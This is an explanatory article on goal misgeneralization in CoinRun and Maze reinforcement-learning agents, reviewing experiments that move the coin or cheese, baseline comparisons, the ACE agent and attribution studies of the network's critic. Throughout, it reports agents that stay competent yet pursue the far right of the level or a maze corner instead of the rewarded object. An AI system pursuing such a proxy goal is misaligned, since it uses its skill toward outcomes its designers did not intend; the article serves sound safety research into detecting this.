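# Testing what CoinRun and maze-solving agents pursue: the coin, the cheese or a location

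## What are the two agents, and what might each be pursuing?

CoinRun and Maze are small video games in which the player has to reach an object. In CoinRun the object is a coin at the right-hand end of an obstacle course, and in Maze it is a piece of cheese. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI built both games for experiments in reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. When the player succeeds, the game gives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make the behaviour that led to the reward more likely. The agent is the trained network together with the character it controls.

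Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on both games and then moved the coin or cheese. The agents still played competently, but they often headed for the place where the object used to be. The object had been in that place during training, so a near-perfect training score is equally consistent with an agent that pursues the coin and one that pursues the end of the level. Researchers have since used these agents as test cases for finding out what a network pursues when its training record is compatible with several answers.

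### The two games

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game like *Sonic the Hedgehog* but much simpler. The character starts at the far left of the level, and the coin lies at the far right. Between them are saws, chasms and enemies that pace back and forth, all of them deadly. Each attempt at a level, called an episode, ends when the character dies or touches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. Only touching the coin earns a reward, which is 10 in the version that Langosco and colleagues used.

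At each step the agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image centred on the character. The image shows only the nearby part of the level, so the coin is out of sight for much of the way. Even an agent that pursued only the coin would therefore have to run right for a while before the coin came into view.

The agent answers each image with one of 15 button combinations, several of which do nothing. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, list the ones that have an effect in CoinRun: left, right, up (a jump), the two upward diagonals, and down, which cancels a jump or steps the character off a box. (Their own agent was a different and smaller one. They trained it on the original CoinRun, which painted the character's speed into a corner of the image; the version that Langosco and colleagues used does not.)

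In Maze, the player is a mouse that starts in the bottom-left corner and can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, and here the 64-by-64 image shows the whole maze at once, with padding around the smaller ones. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, point out that these mazes contain no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares. If the cheese is not on the way to the top-right corner, the paths to the cheese and to the corner therefore split at a single square, called the decision square. What the mouse does there is the most direct evidence of which target it pursues.

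### What random levels vary and what they leave fixed

Both games generate their levels procedurally, which means that a program builds each level from a number called the seed, and a new seed gives a new level. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) gathered 16 such games, including CoinRun and Maze, into a collection named Procgen. They wanted to prevent agents from memorising levels. If a game's levels never change, an agent can score well by repeating a sequence of button presses that happened to work, so a high score is weak evidence that it can play the game.

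To demonstrate the problem, the researchers trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels. In most of the games, the agents became competent over the first several levels, which looked like progress. But when the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that carried over. The 2018 CoinRun paper had already measured the effect. Agents that Cobbe and colleagues trained on 100 levels completed 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, the gap nearly vanished, and agents completed 98% of both training and new levels.

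Training on many random levels forces an agent to learn the skills of the game, but not which feature of the game the reward depends on, unless the generator varies that feature too. The CoinRun generator varies the number and type of platform sections, the position of the crates, and the position and type of the obstacles, but it always puts the coin at the far right. The actual reward, *R*, is 10 for touching the coin. Suppose another reward, *R′*, gave 10 for reaching the end of the level. A successful run would earn the same under *R* and *R′* in every level the generator can produce, so generating more levels would only add cases in which the two agree.

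Langosco and colleagues made the maze agents' goal ambiguous by changing the training mazes. In the original Maze the cheese lies at a random spot, but in their version it always lay in or near the upper right corner. They credit the idea to Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who in 2020 outlined an experiment to produce a network whose capabilities carry over to a new setting while its objective does not. In his example, an agent learns to reach the exit of small mazes, where a green arrow marks the exit. The experimenter then places the agent in a larger maze, with the arrow away from the exit, and watches whether it seeks the arrow or the exit.

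In that sketch, the place was the intended goal and the object was the proxy, meaning something that goes along with reward in training but may not do so elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues reverse the roles, treating the cheese as the goal and the corner as the proxy. The training data fit both readings equally well, and only the designer's intention, which the network has no access to, favours one over the other. Hubinger also saw a weakness in such experiments, which is that if the experimenter deliberately makes two rewards identical in training, it is not very surprising if the network generalises according to the wrong one. This objection has some force against the maze experiment but much less against CoinRun, because the coin and the end of the level already went together in the game as OpenAI published it, years before anyone used it for this purpose.

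### From an image to a move

The network has two outputs. The policy, or actor, turns the current image into a probability for each action, and the game draws one action at random according to those probabilities. The value function, or critic, turns the same image into a single number that estimates the reward still to come.

The only reward is the 10 at the end of the level, and training discounts it by a factor of 0.999 for each step of delay. If the agent will touch the coin *T* steps from now, the correct value for the critic to estimate is 10 × 0.999^*T*. When *T* is uncertain, the correct value is the average of that quantity, with failed attempts counting as zero. A coin 50 steps away is worth about 9.5, and one 500 steps away about 6.1. (The training code rescales rewards, so the critic's raw outputs may be on a different scale.) The correct value rises as the character nears the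 end of the level. A critic could be accurate in training whether its estimate depends on seeing the coin or on seeing the end wall, so the critic has the same ambiguity as the actor.

The training algorithm is proximal policy optimization, or PPO. It works in rounds:

1. The agent plays for a while (256 steps at a time, in many copies of the game in parallel).
2. The algorithm compares how each action turned out with what the critic had estimated.
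3. It makes actions that turned out better than estimated more probable and actions that turned out worse less probable, with a limit on how far one round can shift the policy.
4. It corrects the critic towards the rewards that actually arrived.

The critic thus shapes the actor during training but does not affect the agent's actions once play begins. A test that shows what raises the critic's estimate is evidence about the critic, and using it to draw conclusions about what the agent does requires a further argument.

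The actor and critic consist mostly of a convolutional network that they share. The first layer passes a set of small filters over the image. Each filter computes one number, called an activation, at every position, and the resulting grid of activations is called a channel. Each later layer passes its own filters over all the channels from the layer before it. Because each channel keeps the layout of the image, an activation in the upper left of a channel mostly reflects what is in the upper left of the image. Mini and colleagues count 128 channels of 16 by 16 positions each about halfway through the maze network, for a total of 32,768 activations.

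A forward pass is one run of the network, from image to outputs. Training sets the network's parameters, the numbers that define its filters. A forward pass uses these parameters without changing them and computes new activations for each image. A researcher can therefore intervene in a trained network without retraining it, by overwriting some activations partway through a forward pass and letting the remaining layers finish.

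The network also has no memory, so its choice depends only on the current image. This limits the agent but makes it easier to study, because researchers can learn what it would do at a given square by putting the mouse there and running one forward pass.

### The training runs

Langosco and colleagues trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, an average of 2,000 steps per level. One run took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor. All the agents share the same basic design. The maze network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters, far fewer than a language model has, but still far too many for anyone to work out what the network does by reading them.

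They trained 15 networks for the maze. The cheese was always in the corner square for the first, somewhere in the top-right 2 by 2 squares for the second, and so on up to 15 by 15. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network trained with cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. In its training, the cheese was sometimes outside the exact corner, but never more than a few squares away. Most of the task was reaching the 5 by 5 region, and the rest was finding the cheese within it. A policy that responds to both the region and the cheese is therefore a natural result of this training.

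### Two ways to fail

An agent is out of distribution when it faces a kind of situation that was not in its training, such as a CoinRun level with the coin halfway along. If it earns little reward there, this could have either of two very different causes.

In a capability failure, the agent stops acting competently, so it dies or gets stuck. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues give the example of a CoinRun agent whose images they corrupted by changing the contrast. In goal misgeneralization, the agent still acts capably but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for. In CoinRun, for example, it clears every obstacle but runs past the coin. The paper also has a formal definition, based on whether the agent's path looks more like that of a goal-seeking policy than an aimless one. The difference matters for safety because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents,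 while a competent agent with the wrong goal uses its skill to pursue the wrong outcome.

Goal misgeneralization also differs from a badly chosen reward. When a designer rewards the wrong thing, the agent misbehaves while scoring well. In CoinRun the reward was right, since the agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, and an agent that misbehaves scores badly on that reward.

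### The rival hypotheses

Saying that an agent "pursues something other than the coin" leaves its actual goal unspecified. CoinRun has at least four candidate goals, all of which a normal training level satisfies at once. The agent could be pursuing the coin, which is an object, or the end wall, which is another object. Langosco and colleagues raise the possibility that it heads for a tall, left-facing wall. It could also be pursuing the far end of the level, which is a place, regardless of what is there, or just moving right, which is a direction with no destination.

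The maze agent might be pursuing the cheese, the top-right corner, or a mixture in which features of the particular maze determine which target it pursues. Mini and colleagues favour the mixture. The agent may also have other goals. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a post from the same project, Turner and colleagues (2023) report that they had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first dismissed the mazes that fitted neither as exceptions. They later decided that this was a mistake and that the agent's goals are richer than those two.

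For each hypothesis, the table gives one observation that would count against it. Observations in favour are easier to get but less informative. For instance, an agent that merely runs right will bump into some coins on the way, so collecting a coin is weak evidence that the agent was pursuing it. A single observation can also count against two hypotheses. If an agent goes through the end wall and keeps going, that is evidence against both the wall and the usual end of the level as its target.

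| Game | The agent pursues | An observation that would count against this |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | the coin | The agent passes a coin within easy reach and runs on to the end of the level. |
| CoinRun | the end wall | The experimenter makes the end wall passable, and the agent goes through it and does not come back. |
| CoinRun | the far end of the level | The agent stops at a copy of the end wall placed halfway along, although the way on is open. |
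| CoinRun | moving right | The agent turns back to the left to reach something it has already passed. |
| Maze | the cheese | At the decision square the agent takes the path to the corner, although the cheese is only a few steps away. |
| Maze | the top-right corner | At the decision square the agent leaves the path to the corner and goes to the cheese. |
| Maze | a mixture that depends on the maze | Features of the maze, such as the distance to the cheese, predict the agent's choice no better than always guessing its more common choice. |

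## What happens when the coin or the cheese is moved?

The simplest way to tell whether an agent seeks the coin or the end of the level is to move the coin. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first version of the goal misgeneralization paper, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on ordinary CoinRun. They then tested it, without further training, on newly generated levels with the coin at a random reachable location.

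When the coin was moved, the CoinRun agent still avoided obstacles in levels it had never seen, but it usually went past the coin and carried on to the far right. Koch and colleagues write that it "generally ignores the coin completely", although it sometimes ran into the coin by accident. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with their own agent and found the same behaviour. In their published videos, which they say are hand-picked, the agent dodges monsters all the way to the end of the level, and the episode then runs out of time with no reward.

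### Counting the failures separately

Koch and colleagues count capability failures, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, separately from runs in which it reaches the end of the level without getting the coin.

The 2022 version of the paper measures the two failures in different environments, so readers cannot add the two rates to get a total failure rate or subtract them from 100% to get the share of coins collected. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem in their own two-object mazes by recording, for the same 100 episodes, which object the agent reached first and how often it reached neither.

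### Why the share of coins collected misleads

Reporting only how often the agent gets the coin can hide whether it pursues the coin. That rate is roughly how often the character survives long enough to reach the coin's position, multiplied by how often it touches the coin once there. An agent that always goes for the coin but dies on the way in four runs out of ten collects 60% of the coins. An agent that never dies and takes no notice of coins, but happens to bump into six out of ten, also collects 60%.

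In CoinRun, the character can easily bump into the coin because it is often in the way. Shah and colleagues, for instance, chose a horizontal position for the coin and dropped it until it landed on something solid, which may well be ground the character is about to run across.

So the collection rate needs to be compared with a baseline, the rate at which the agent would collect coins if it could not see them. In the 2022 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues included a baseline based on an invisible coin. Their agent missed the coin less often than the baseline. This fits badly with their description of the agent, because the two rates should be about the same if it ignored the coin completely.

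One possible explanation is that the coin attracts the agent weakly, so the agent changes its path when the coin is close but doesn't turn round to get it. Another is that seeing a coin in an unfamiliar place changes the agent's jumps in a way that happens to produce more collisions. The comparison is not enough to distinguish these explanations, but it does suggest that it is fair to say the agent "generally ignores" the coin and too strong to say it does so "completely".

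Shah and colleagues ran a similar control and got a different result. They tested the same agent with the coin visible and invisible, over 1,000 episodes for each of ten training runs, and the average reward was nearly identical. They conclude that this agent collects coins by accident, which seems right for their agent. But they trained it with a different algorithm (V-MPO instead of PPO), gave it a memory, and used about 100 million levels instead of 100,000. So their agent could be indifferent to the coin while the other one is slightly drawn to it.

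### Does the misplaced coin register at all?

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a CoinRun agent with PPO on the usual levels, then ran it on 1,000 levels with moved coins and let it ask for help. Whenever the agent's probabilities over actions showed unusual uncertainty, a second agent, trained with moved coins, chose the action.

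The first agent's requests for help clustered at the far right wall, and it rarely asked for help when it met the coin. If a coin in the wrong place had disrupted its choices, the requests should have clustered around the coin.

Trinh and colleagues then trained two more networks to control when the second agent took over. One received the game image and switched to the second agent 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the activations in the first agent's second-to-last layer. It switched 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, and it seemed to be responding to ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest from this that the first agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

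The experiment is only weak evidence that the agent's network holds no trace of the coin. Asking for help near ledges was a good strategy in these levels, so the network that asks for help had little need to pick up a faint trace. The agent of Koch and colleagues also apparently did better than one blind to the coin, which it could not have done without some trace of the coin in its network. The experiment does show fairly clearly that meeting a misplaced coin rarely makes this agent less certain about what to do next.

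### A 59% success rate that is mostly accident

The best source for percentages is *CoinRun*, a 2023 paper by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues from the company Aligned AI. They trained a standard agent for as long, and on as many levels, as Langosco and colleagues had, then tested it on 50,000 new levels with the coin in a random place. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. From this figure alone, the agent seems to go for the coin more often than not.

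Their baseline is a player with no neural network and no view of the game. At each step it picks at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels. (A news report by Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, describes this player as "just performing random actions", which is misleading. A player that pressed all the buttons at random would go left as often as right and would presumably do far worse.)

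| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Margin over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: random rightward moves | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| "Prudent" ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent with one human answer | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The standard agent's margin of 3.63 points over the baseline player is too large to be luck in the draw of levels. With 50,000 levels for each player, the standard error of the difference is only about 0.3 points. But the margin is not evidence that the agent seeks the coin, because the baseline player cannot see monsters or chasms any more than it can see coins. The agent's score of 59.13 is about 6.5% higher than the baseline's 55.50, so the agent could produce the whole margin by surviving as far as the coin 6.5% more often, without ever reacting to a coin. Armstrong and colleagues think an explanation of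 this kind is plausible, and they looked at the agent's behavior as a check. In one level, it jumps up and down against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin visible on the ground behind it.

An invisible coin is a better baseline, at least when the researcher tests the same agent with and without a visible coin, because the agent's skill at staying alive is then the same in both tests. The choice of baseline also affects comparisons between papers. Armstrong and colleagues say that their score is quite different from the one in Langosco and colleagues' paper, and that one of that paper's authors confirmed the two groups had used different baselines.

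### How the ACE agent learns to go back for the coin

The last two rows of the table are for agents that Aligned AI built to avoid the failure. ACE stands for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) use the title phrase to mean taking features that an agent learned in training and extending them safely to new settings.

The ACE agent first learns on ordinary levels which situations bring a reward. It then explores 50 levels with moved coins, mainly by going right, and stores images from the first 50 steps without receiving any reward. The algorithm compares these images with the training record and produces two candidate reward functions. In CoinRun, one amounted to "get to the right" and the other to "get the coin".

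One option is a "prudent" agent, which maximises the average of the two candidate reward functions and so tries to do both things. The other is to show a person two images, one that scores highly under each function, and ask which shows success. The agent then trains for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function in place of the real reward.

ACE's algorithm is proprietary, so how it produces its two candidates is not public. Armstrong and colleagues relate it to a family of methods that train several models on the same data and push them to differ. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes one such method, which gives a single network several outputs. Each output must fit the labelled training data, but a penalty discourages the outputs from making matching predictions on unlabelled data from the new setting. They can then end up relying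 on different features of the training data.

These results depend on fairly strong assumptions. The agent has to practise on the new kind of level before the test. The intended goal has to be among the candidates, and the best result depends on a person choosing correctly between them. Armstrong and colleagues say that ACE uses no new reward information in the new environment. This is true of the 65.42% agent but overstated for the 71.70% agent, because the person's choice, though only one bit, is information about the reward.

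The ACE agent is a positive control for testing what an ordinary agent pursues. In the level where the standard agent keeps jumping at the wall, the ACE agent turns back and gets the coin. It collects 71.70% of the coins in the test, which shows that coin-seeking can produce a high score. The standard agent's score is less than a quarter of the way from the blind baseline to the ACE agent's, and better survival could explain even that gain.

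### The same test in the maze

Koch and colleagues trained their first maze agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner and then put it in the original mazes, where the cheese can be anywhere. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. (The text of the 2021 version twice has it going to the *lower* right corner, evidently a slip, since the caption of the accompanying figure has it going to the top right.)

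Accidental successes are easier to account for in the maze than in CoinRun. There is only one direct path to the corner, so a mouse that takes it finds the cheese only if the cheese is on that path. If the path covers 30 of a maze's 100 open squares, a mouse that ignores cheese will still find it in about 30% of random placements. A researcher can calculate this percentage for any maze, or leave out the mazes in which the cheese is on the path.

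In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt this experiment in their own code, with the cheese usually in the top-left corner, and took more care to rule out incompetence. They measured how well the agents did in ordinary mazes, how often they found the cheese in 256 mazes where it had been moved, and how often they reached the empty corner in such mazes. Training never rewarded reaching the corner itself. Agents trained by the standard method, with the cheese always in the corner, did well in ordinary mazes and poorly at finding moved cheese. They still reliably reached the corner, which an agent merely confused by the change would not have done.

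In roughly 7% of the test mazes with moved cheese, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so even a perfect cheese-seeking agent would fall short of a full score.

### The hypotheses that survive

Moving the object rules out the designer's preferred hypothesis, that the agent simply pursues the coin or the cheese. In CoinRun, the agent runs past coins within its reach. The coin may still attract it weakly, at least in the case of the agent Koch and colleagues trained. The result is also limited to agents trained with the object always in its usual place, since more varied training can produce an agent that does go for the coin.

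Moving the coin doesn't show whether the agent is pursuing the end wall, the far end of the level or simply movement to the right. The wall is still at the end and the end is still on the right, so all three goals predict the same run. Koch and colleagues describe what their agent learned as "reach the far right end of the level" in one place and as "move right" in another, and nothing in this test favours either description. Deciding between them requires changing the wall.

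The maze agent must be finding a route to a place, because the way to the corner often leads left or down for a stretch, and a mouse that only moved up and right would get stuck in the first dead end. This makes it harder to believe the suggestion that the maze agent, too, may have learned something as simple as a direction. The agent that trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares is less consistent in its choices.

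## Does attribution show that the CoinRun agent values the coin?

In 2020, before Koch and colleagues moved the coin, Hilton and colleagues found a feature in a CoinRun network that responds to coins and raises the critic's estimate of future reward. This looks like evidence that the agent pursues the coin, but an agent controlled by the same network runs past coins that are away from their usual place. Either their method gave a wrong description of the network or, as seems more likely, its results meant something narrower than "the agent values the coin".

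### Dividing the critic's estimate among activations

Hilton and colleagues used attribution, a family of methods that divide one output of a network among the inputs or activations that produced it. They mostly studied the critic's output, which they interpreted as the time-discounted probability of completing the level and reported as a percentage.

Their network has five convolutional layers, and they took the activations from the third, which has 32 channels. They found the features at the other layers much harder to interpret. *A*(*x*) denotes the activations in the third layer when the network receives image *x*, and *F* denotes everything the network does between that layer and the critic's output. The critic's estimate is then *V*(*x*) = *F*(*A*(*x*)).

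A simple way to attribute *V*(*x*) is to take the slope of *F* with respect to each activation (how much *F* changes per unit of that activation) and multiply it by the activation. But *F* is not a straight line, so the slope at the final point can differ from the slope on the way there. Integrated gradients, the method that Hilton and colleagues chose, averages the slope over a path instead. It scales all the activations up together from zero to their actual values, with α going from 0 to 1:

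attribution of activation *i* = *A*ᵢ(*x*) × ∫₀¹ (∂*F*/∂*a*ᵢ)(α*A*(*x*)) dα

The attributions of all the activations sum to exactly *V*(*x*) − *F*(0), the estimate minus what the network would give if the whole layer were zero. Hilton and colleagues call a positive attribution "good news" and a negative one "bad news".

For a small example, suppose the layer had only two activations, *c* for a coin detector and *w* for an end-wall detector, and the rest of the network computed

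*F*(*c*, *w*) = 0.5 + 0.2*w* + 0.2*cw*

Here the wall alone adds 0.2 to the estimate. A coin adds another 0.2, but only if the wall is there too. When both are in view, *c* = *w* = 1 and the estimate is 0.9, so the amount to divide between them is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

- The slope with respect to *c* is 0.2*w*. Along the path *w* equals α, so the slope averages 0.1, and the coin gets 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.
- The slope with respect to *w* is 0.2 + 0.2*c*, which averages 0.3, so the wall gets 0.3.

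The two parts add up to 0.4, as they should. Slopes taken only at the end of the path would have given 0.2 and 0.4, which is more than there is to divide. (Hilton and colleagues approximate the integral with ten values of α, from 0.1 to 1. In this example that would give 0.11 and 0.31, a total of 0.42.)

If the coin is moved away from the wall, so that *c* = 1 and *w* = 0, the slope with respect to *c* is zero along the whole path. The coin's attribution is therefore zero, even though the coin detector is as active as before. The attribution of 0.1 was correct for the first image, but it was not a fixed value that the network assigns to coins in any position.

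### From 32 channels to a coin feature

One image yields thousands of attributions, because each of the 32 channels has an activation at every position. To reduce them to something a person can look at, Hilton and colleagues sampled a few thousand images from the agent's play and put the attributions in a table *M*, with a row for each position in each image and a column for each channel. They then used non-negative matrix factorization to approximate *M* by the product of two much smaller tables, *M* ≈ *UH*, neither of which contains negative numbers. Each row of *H* is a feature, a list of 32 weights, one per channel. Each row of *U* gives the amount of each feature at one position in one image.

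Attributions can be negative, but the factorization accepts only non-negative numbers, so the researchers separated the positive and negative parts and stacked them as extra rows. Most of the resulting features had nearly all their weight on one channel, so the factorization in effect picked out the channels that most affected the critic's output.

Hilton and colleagues labelled each feature by hand after looking at the image patches that activated it most strongly. In one example with four features, the labels were buzzsaw, coin, enemy moving left, and agent or enemy moving right. The coin was therefore among the objects that accounted for most of the critic's estimate, and its attribution was usually positive. When they factorized the activations themselves into 16 features, one responded to coins and another to long left-facing walls, so this layer apparently has separate detectors for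 two of the rival targets.

The coin feature responds both to coins and to the square in the top left of the image that shows the character's horizontal speed, when that square is white because the character is running right at full speed. Coins never appeared in the left half of the images that the researchers sampled, because the character cannot get past the coin in ordinary levels. An agent that runs past a moved coin will have the coin on its left, which did not happen in training.

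A background shape in the game provided a rough test of the coin feature. Hilton and colleagues searched the agent's play for moments when the critic's estimate was very different from what followed. At one of these, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step, although no coin was in view. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background had activated the coin feature, and the researchers describe the network as having mistaken the shape for a coin.

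This is fairly good evidence that something coin-like can raise the critic's estimate. But the shape was next to a wall, where a coin would be in training, so the incident fits the two-activation example above and a critic that values coins anywhere equally well. The error also didn't affect what the agent did.

### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

An attribution could be numerically correct even if the feature's label is wrong. Hilton and colleagues therefore tested two of their labels by editing the network's weights to make the agent blind to the object each label named, then counting how often the agent died.

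Let **v** be a feature's list of 32 weights. The edit multiplies the weights of the next layer by the matrix *P* = *I* − **vv**ᵀ/‖**v**‖², which removes only the part of the activations along **v**. Since nearly all of **v**'s weight is on one channel, this is close to cutting every connection from that channel. Each row of the table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that the agent failed, by the object it hit.

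| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit raised deaths by buzzsaw about 34-fold and left other kinds of failure roughly unchanged. So the buzzsaw label was right, and the feature affects the agent's actions as well as the critic's estimates. The enemy edit also affected enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn around.

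The last row shows that the edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. Making buzzsaws invisible added 31.83 percentage points of failures, and the edit added 12.39, or 39% of that. Repeating the edit could raise that share to about 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws, and it could also have ways of detecting coins that don't depend on the coin feature.

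Hilton and colleagues report no such edit for the coin. On ordinary levels it would have shown little, because an agent that always runs to the right will collect the coin at the end whether or not it can see it. An informative test would move the coins and check whether the edited agent collects fewer of them than the original.

### The same network with the coin moved

Hilton and colleagues published their network's weights, and jbkjr (Jack Koch's username) and Langosco (2021) ran the network in their own levels with moved coins. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, their post accompanying the first version of the goal misgeneralization paper, reports that the network behaved just like their own agent, ignoring the coin unless it ran into it by accident. The result appears in a footnote with no count of episodes, but it rules out the easiest way to reconcile the two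 projects, that one group happened to train a coin-seeker and the other did not.

They then used Hilton and colleagues' tools to check whether the critic still valued the coin while the actor ignored it. On levels where the coin had been moved, it generally no longer received positive attribution.

They also repeated the factorization on images from those levels. On ordinary levels, one feature had clearly picked out coins. On these levels, several features had many coins among their strongest examples, some mixed with buzzsaws and some with coloured ground, and none seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings. The post calls these results "somewhat inconclusive" because the network is sensitive to the coin, but it is unclear how.

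The influence of the coin's surroundings is not surprising. Each activation in the third layer depends on a patch of 24 by 24 pixels, about a seventh of the image, based on the layer sizes that Hilton and colleagues list. In training, the patch around a coin regularly included the end wall. A channel that responded to "yellow thing beside a wall" would therefore have looked like a coin detector on every ordinary level.

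What jbkjr and Langosco consider their clearest result is a plot of the critic's estimate over one episode. The estimate may have risen when the coin came into view, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the far right wall. This is a single episode. A commenter asked whether they had tried several, and got no answer in the thread. (The 2022 paper compares the critic's average estimates with and without a coin in view, which is much better evidence.)

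### Pixel gradients

Langosco and colleagues also used attribution in their 2022 paper, but with a simpler method and on a different network, their own agent. They computed the slope of the critic's output with respect to each pixel of the image, then shaded the pixels by the size of the slope. In both ordinary and altered levels, the end wall often got large attributions, while the coin, enemies and buzzsaws got them only occasionally.

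The paper's conclusions from this are cautious and not quite consistent. According to the main text, the wall is highlighted "at least as much as the coin", but according to the caption to the maps, the wall appears more important, with the coin perhaps still somewhat important.

The caution seems right, because these maps contain less information than integrated gradients do. A slope gives the effect of a tiny change in one pixel, and the slopes do not add up to the critic's estimate or to anything else of interest. The researchers divided each map by its own largest value, so readers cannot compare the strength of a coin in one image with the strength of a wall in another. They then blurred the maps over squares of five by five pixels, which can smear a coin into a wall next to it. They used only the magnitudes of the slopes because they found the signs hard to make sense of (buzzsaws sometimes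 came out positive), so a bright patch on a wall does not show whether the wall raised or lowered the estimate.

Such maps are called saliency maps, and they had a poor reputation as evidence before anyone applied them to this question. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers used them to explain agents that play video games, and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute. It recommends treating a map as a source of hypotheses and testing each one by changing the game. That advice has worked well for CoinRun, where the maps suggested that the wall mattered and editing the wall separated the hypotheses.

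### Why a coin can matter in training and not elsewhere

Hilton and colleagues had noticed that attributions usually, but not always, had the expected sign, a difficulty that bears directly on the conflict. In one image, the buzzsaw feature had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right beside it. Their best guess at the cause was collinearity, which means that two things vary together too closely for anyone to separate their effects using the data. One of their examples is the coin and the long wall, which both appear at the end of every level.

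Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or it could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The table also includes a third network, which gives the coin no weight.

| Points for the coin | Points for the wall | Both in view, as in training | Coin alone | Wall alone |
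|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| +3 | −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

All three are equally accurate in training, so which one the network learns depends on the details of the training run. A positive attribution for the coin therefore shows how this network happens to do the calculation, but it does not show that training favoured the coin over the end of the level.

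The signs can mislead for the same reason. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) illustrates a related problem with two inputs, *x*₁ = *s* + *d* and *x*₂ = *d*, where *s* is the signal of interest and *d* is a disturbance. Recovering *s* requires computing *x*₁ − *x*₂, so *x*₂ gets a weight as large in magnitude as that of *x*₁, although it contains no information about *s* and only serves to cancel *d*. The −1 for the wall in the second row may be a correction of this kind, so we shouldn't infer from it that the critic treats walls as evidence of lower reward.

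But collinearity alone doesn't explain what happened on the moved-coin levels. Attribution examines the network itself, so it can distinguish the three rows even though they fit the training data equally well. If the upper layers added up points as in the table, a coin with +1 on ordinary levels would keep its +1 when it appeared alone. In jbkjr and Langosco's analysis, it generally did not. Either the coin feature stopped responding to the coin, or the upper layers combine the features so that the coin's contribution depends on what else is in view, as with the product *cw* in the two-activation example. Such a network would also be as accurate in training as one that valued coins everywhere.

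Hilton and colleagues' broader conclusion, the diversity hypothesis, makes this outcome less surprising. It holds that a network tends to form interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training was diverse enough at that level. As evidence, they trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged how many of each network's features made sense. The average share rose from 20% with 100 levels to 84% with 100,000. They admit that the scoring was subjective and not fully blind, and they consider the hypothesis "highly unproven". If it is right, nothing in training pushed the network to form a coin feature independent of the end of the level, because the coin was always there.

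*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that an explanation of a network's mechanism is always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. Hilton and colleagues explained the critic's estimates on ordinary levels, and no later finding shows that their explanation is wrong for those levels. People make a mistake when they extend it to other levels or to the agent's choices.

### The critic's estimate is not the agent's choice

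A separate problem is that attribution for the critic's estimate doesn't show what drives the agent's choices. In Hilton and colleagues' network, the last layer computes the critic's estimate and a score for each of the nine actions from the same 512 activations. A formula called softmax then turns the action scores into probabilities. Each of these ten outputs has its own weights, so a coin can change the critic's estimate a great deal and the action scores hardly at all.

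The coin can change the agent's scores without changing its behaviour. Softmax makes the probability of each action proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If the coin adds the same amount to all nine scores, the probabilities stay the same.

There is also reason to expect the critic to use features that the actor doesn't need. A visible coin is strong evidence that success is near, so detecting it improves the critic's estimate. On ordinary levels, though, the actor can keep moving right and avoiding death whether or not the coin is in view. Consistent with this, *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that across the Procgen games, agents trained on more levels generalised better but had less accurate critics at the end of training. The paper's explanation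 is that the features needed to play well in every level are not enough to predict value accurately, so a very accurate critic must also rely on incidental details.

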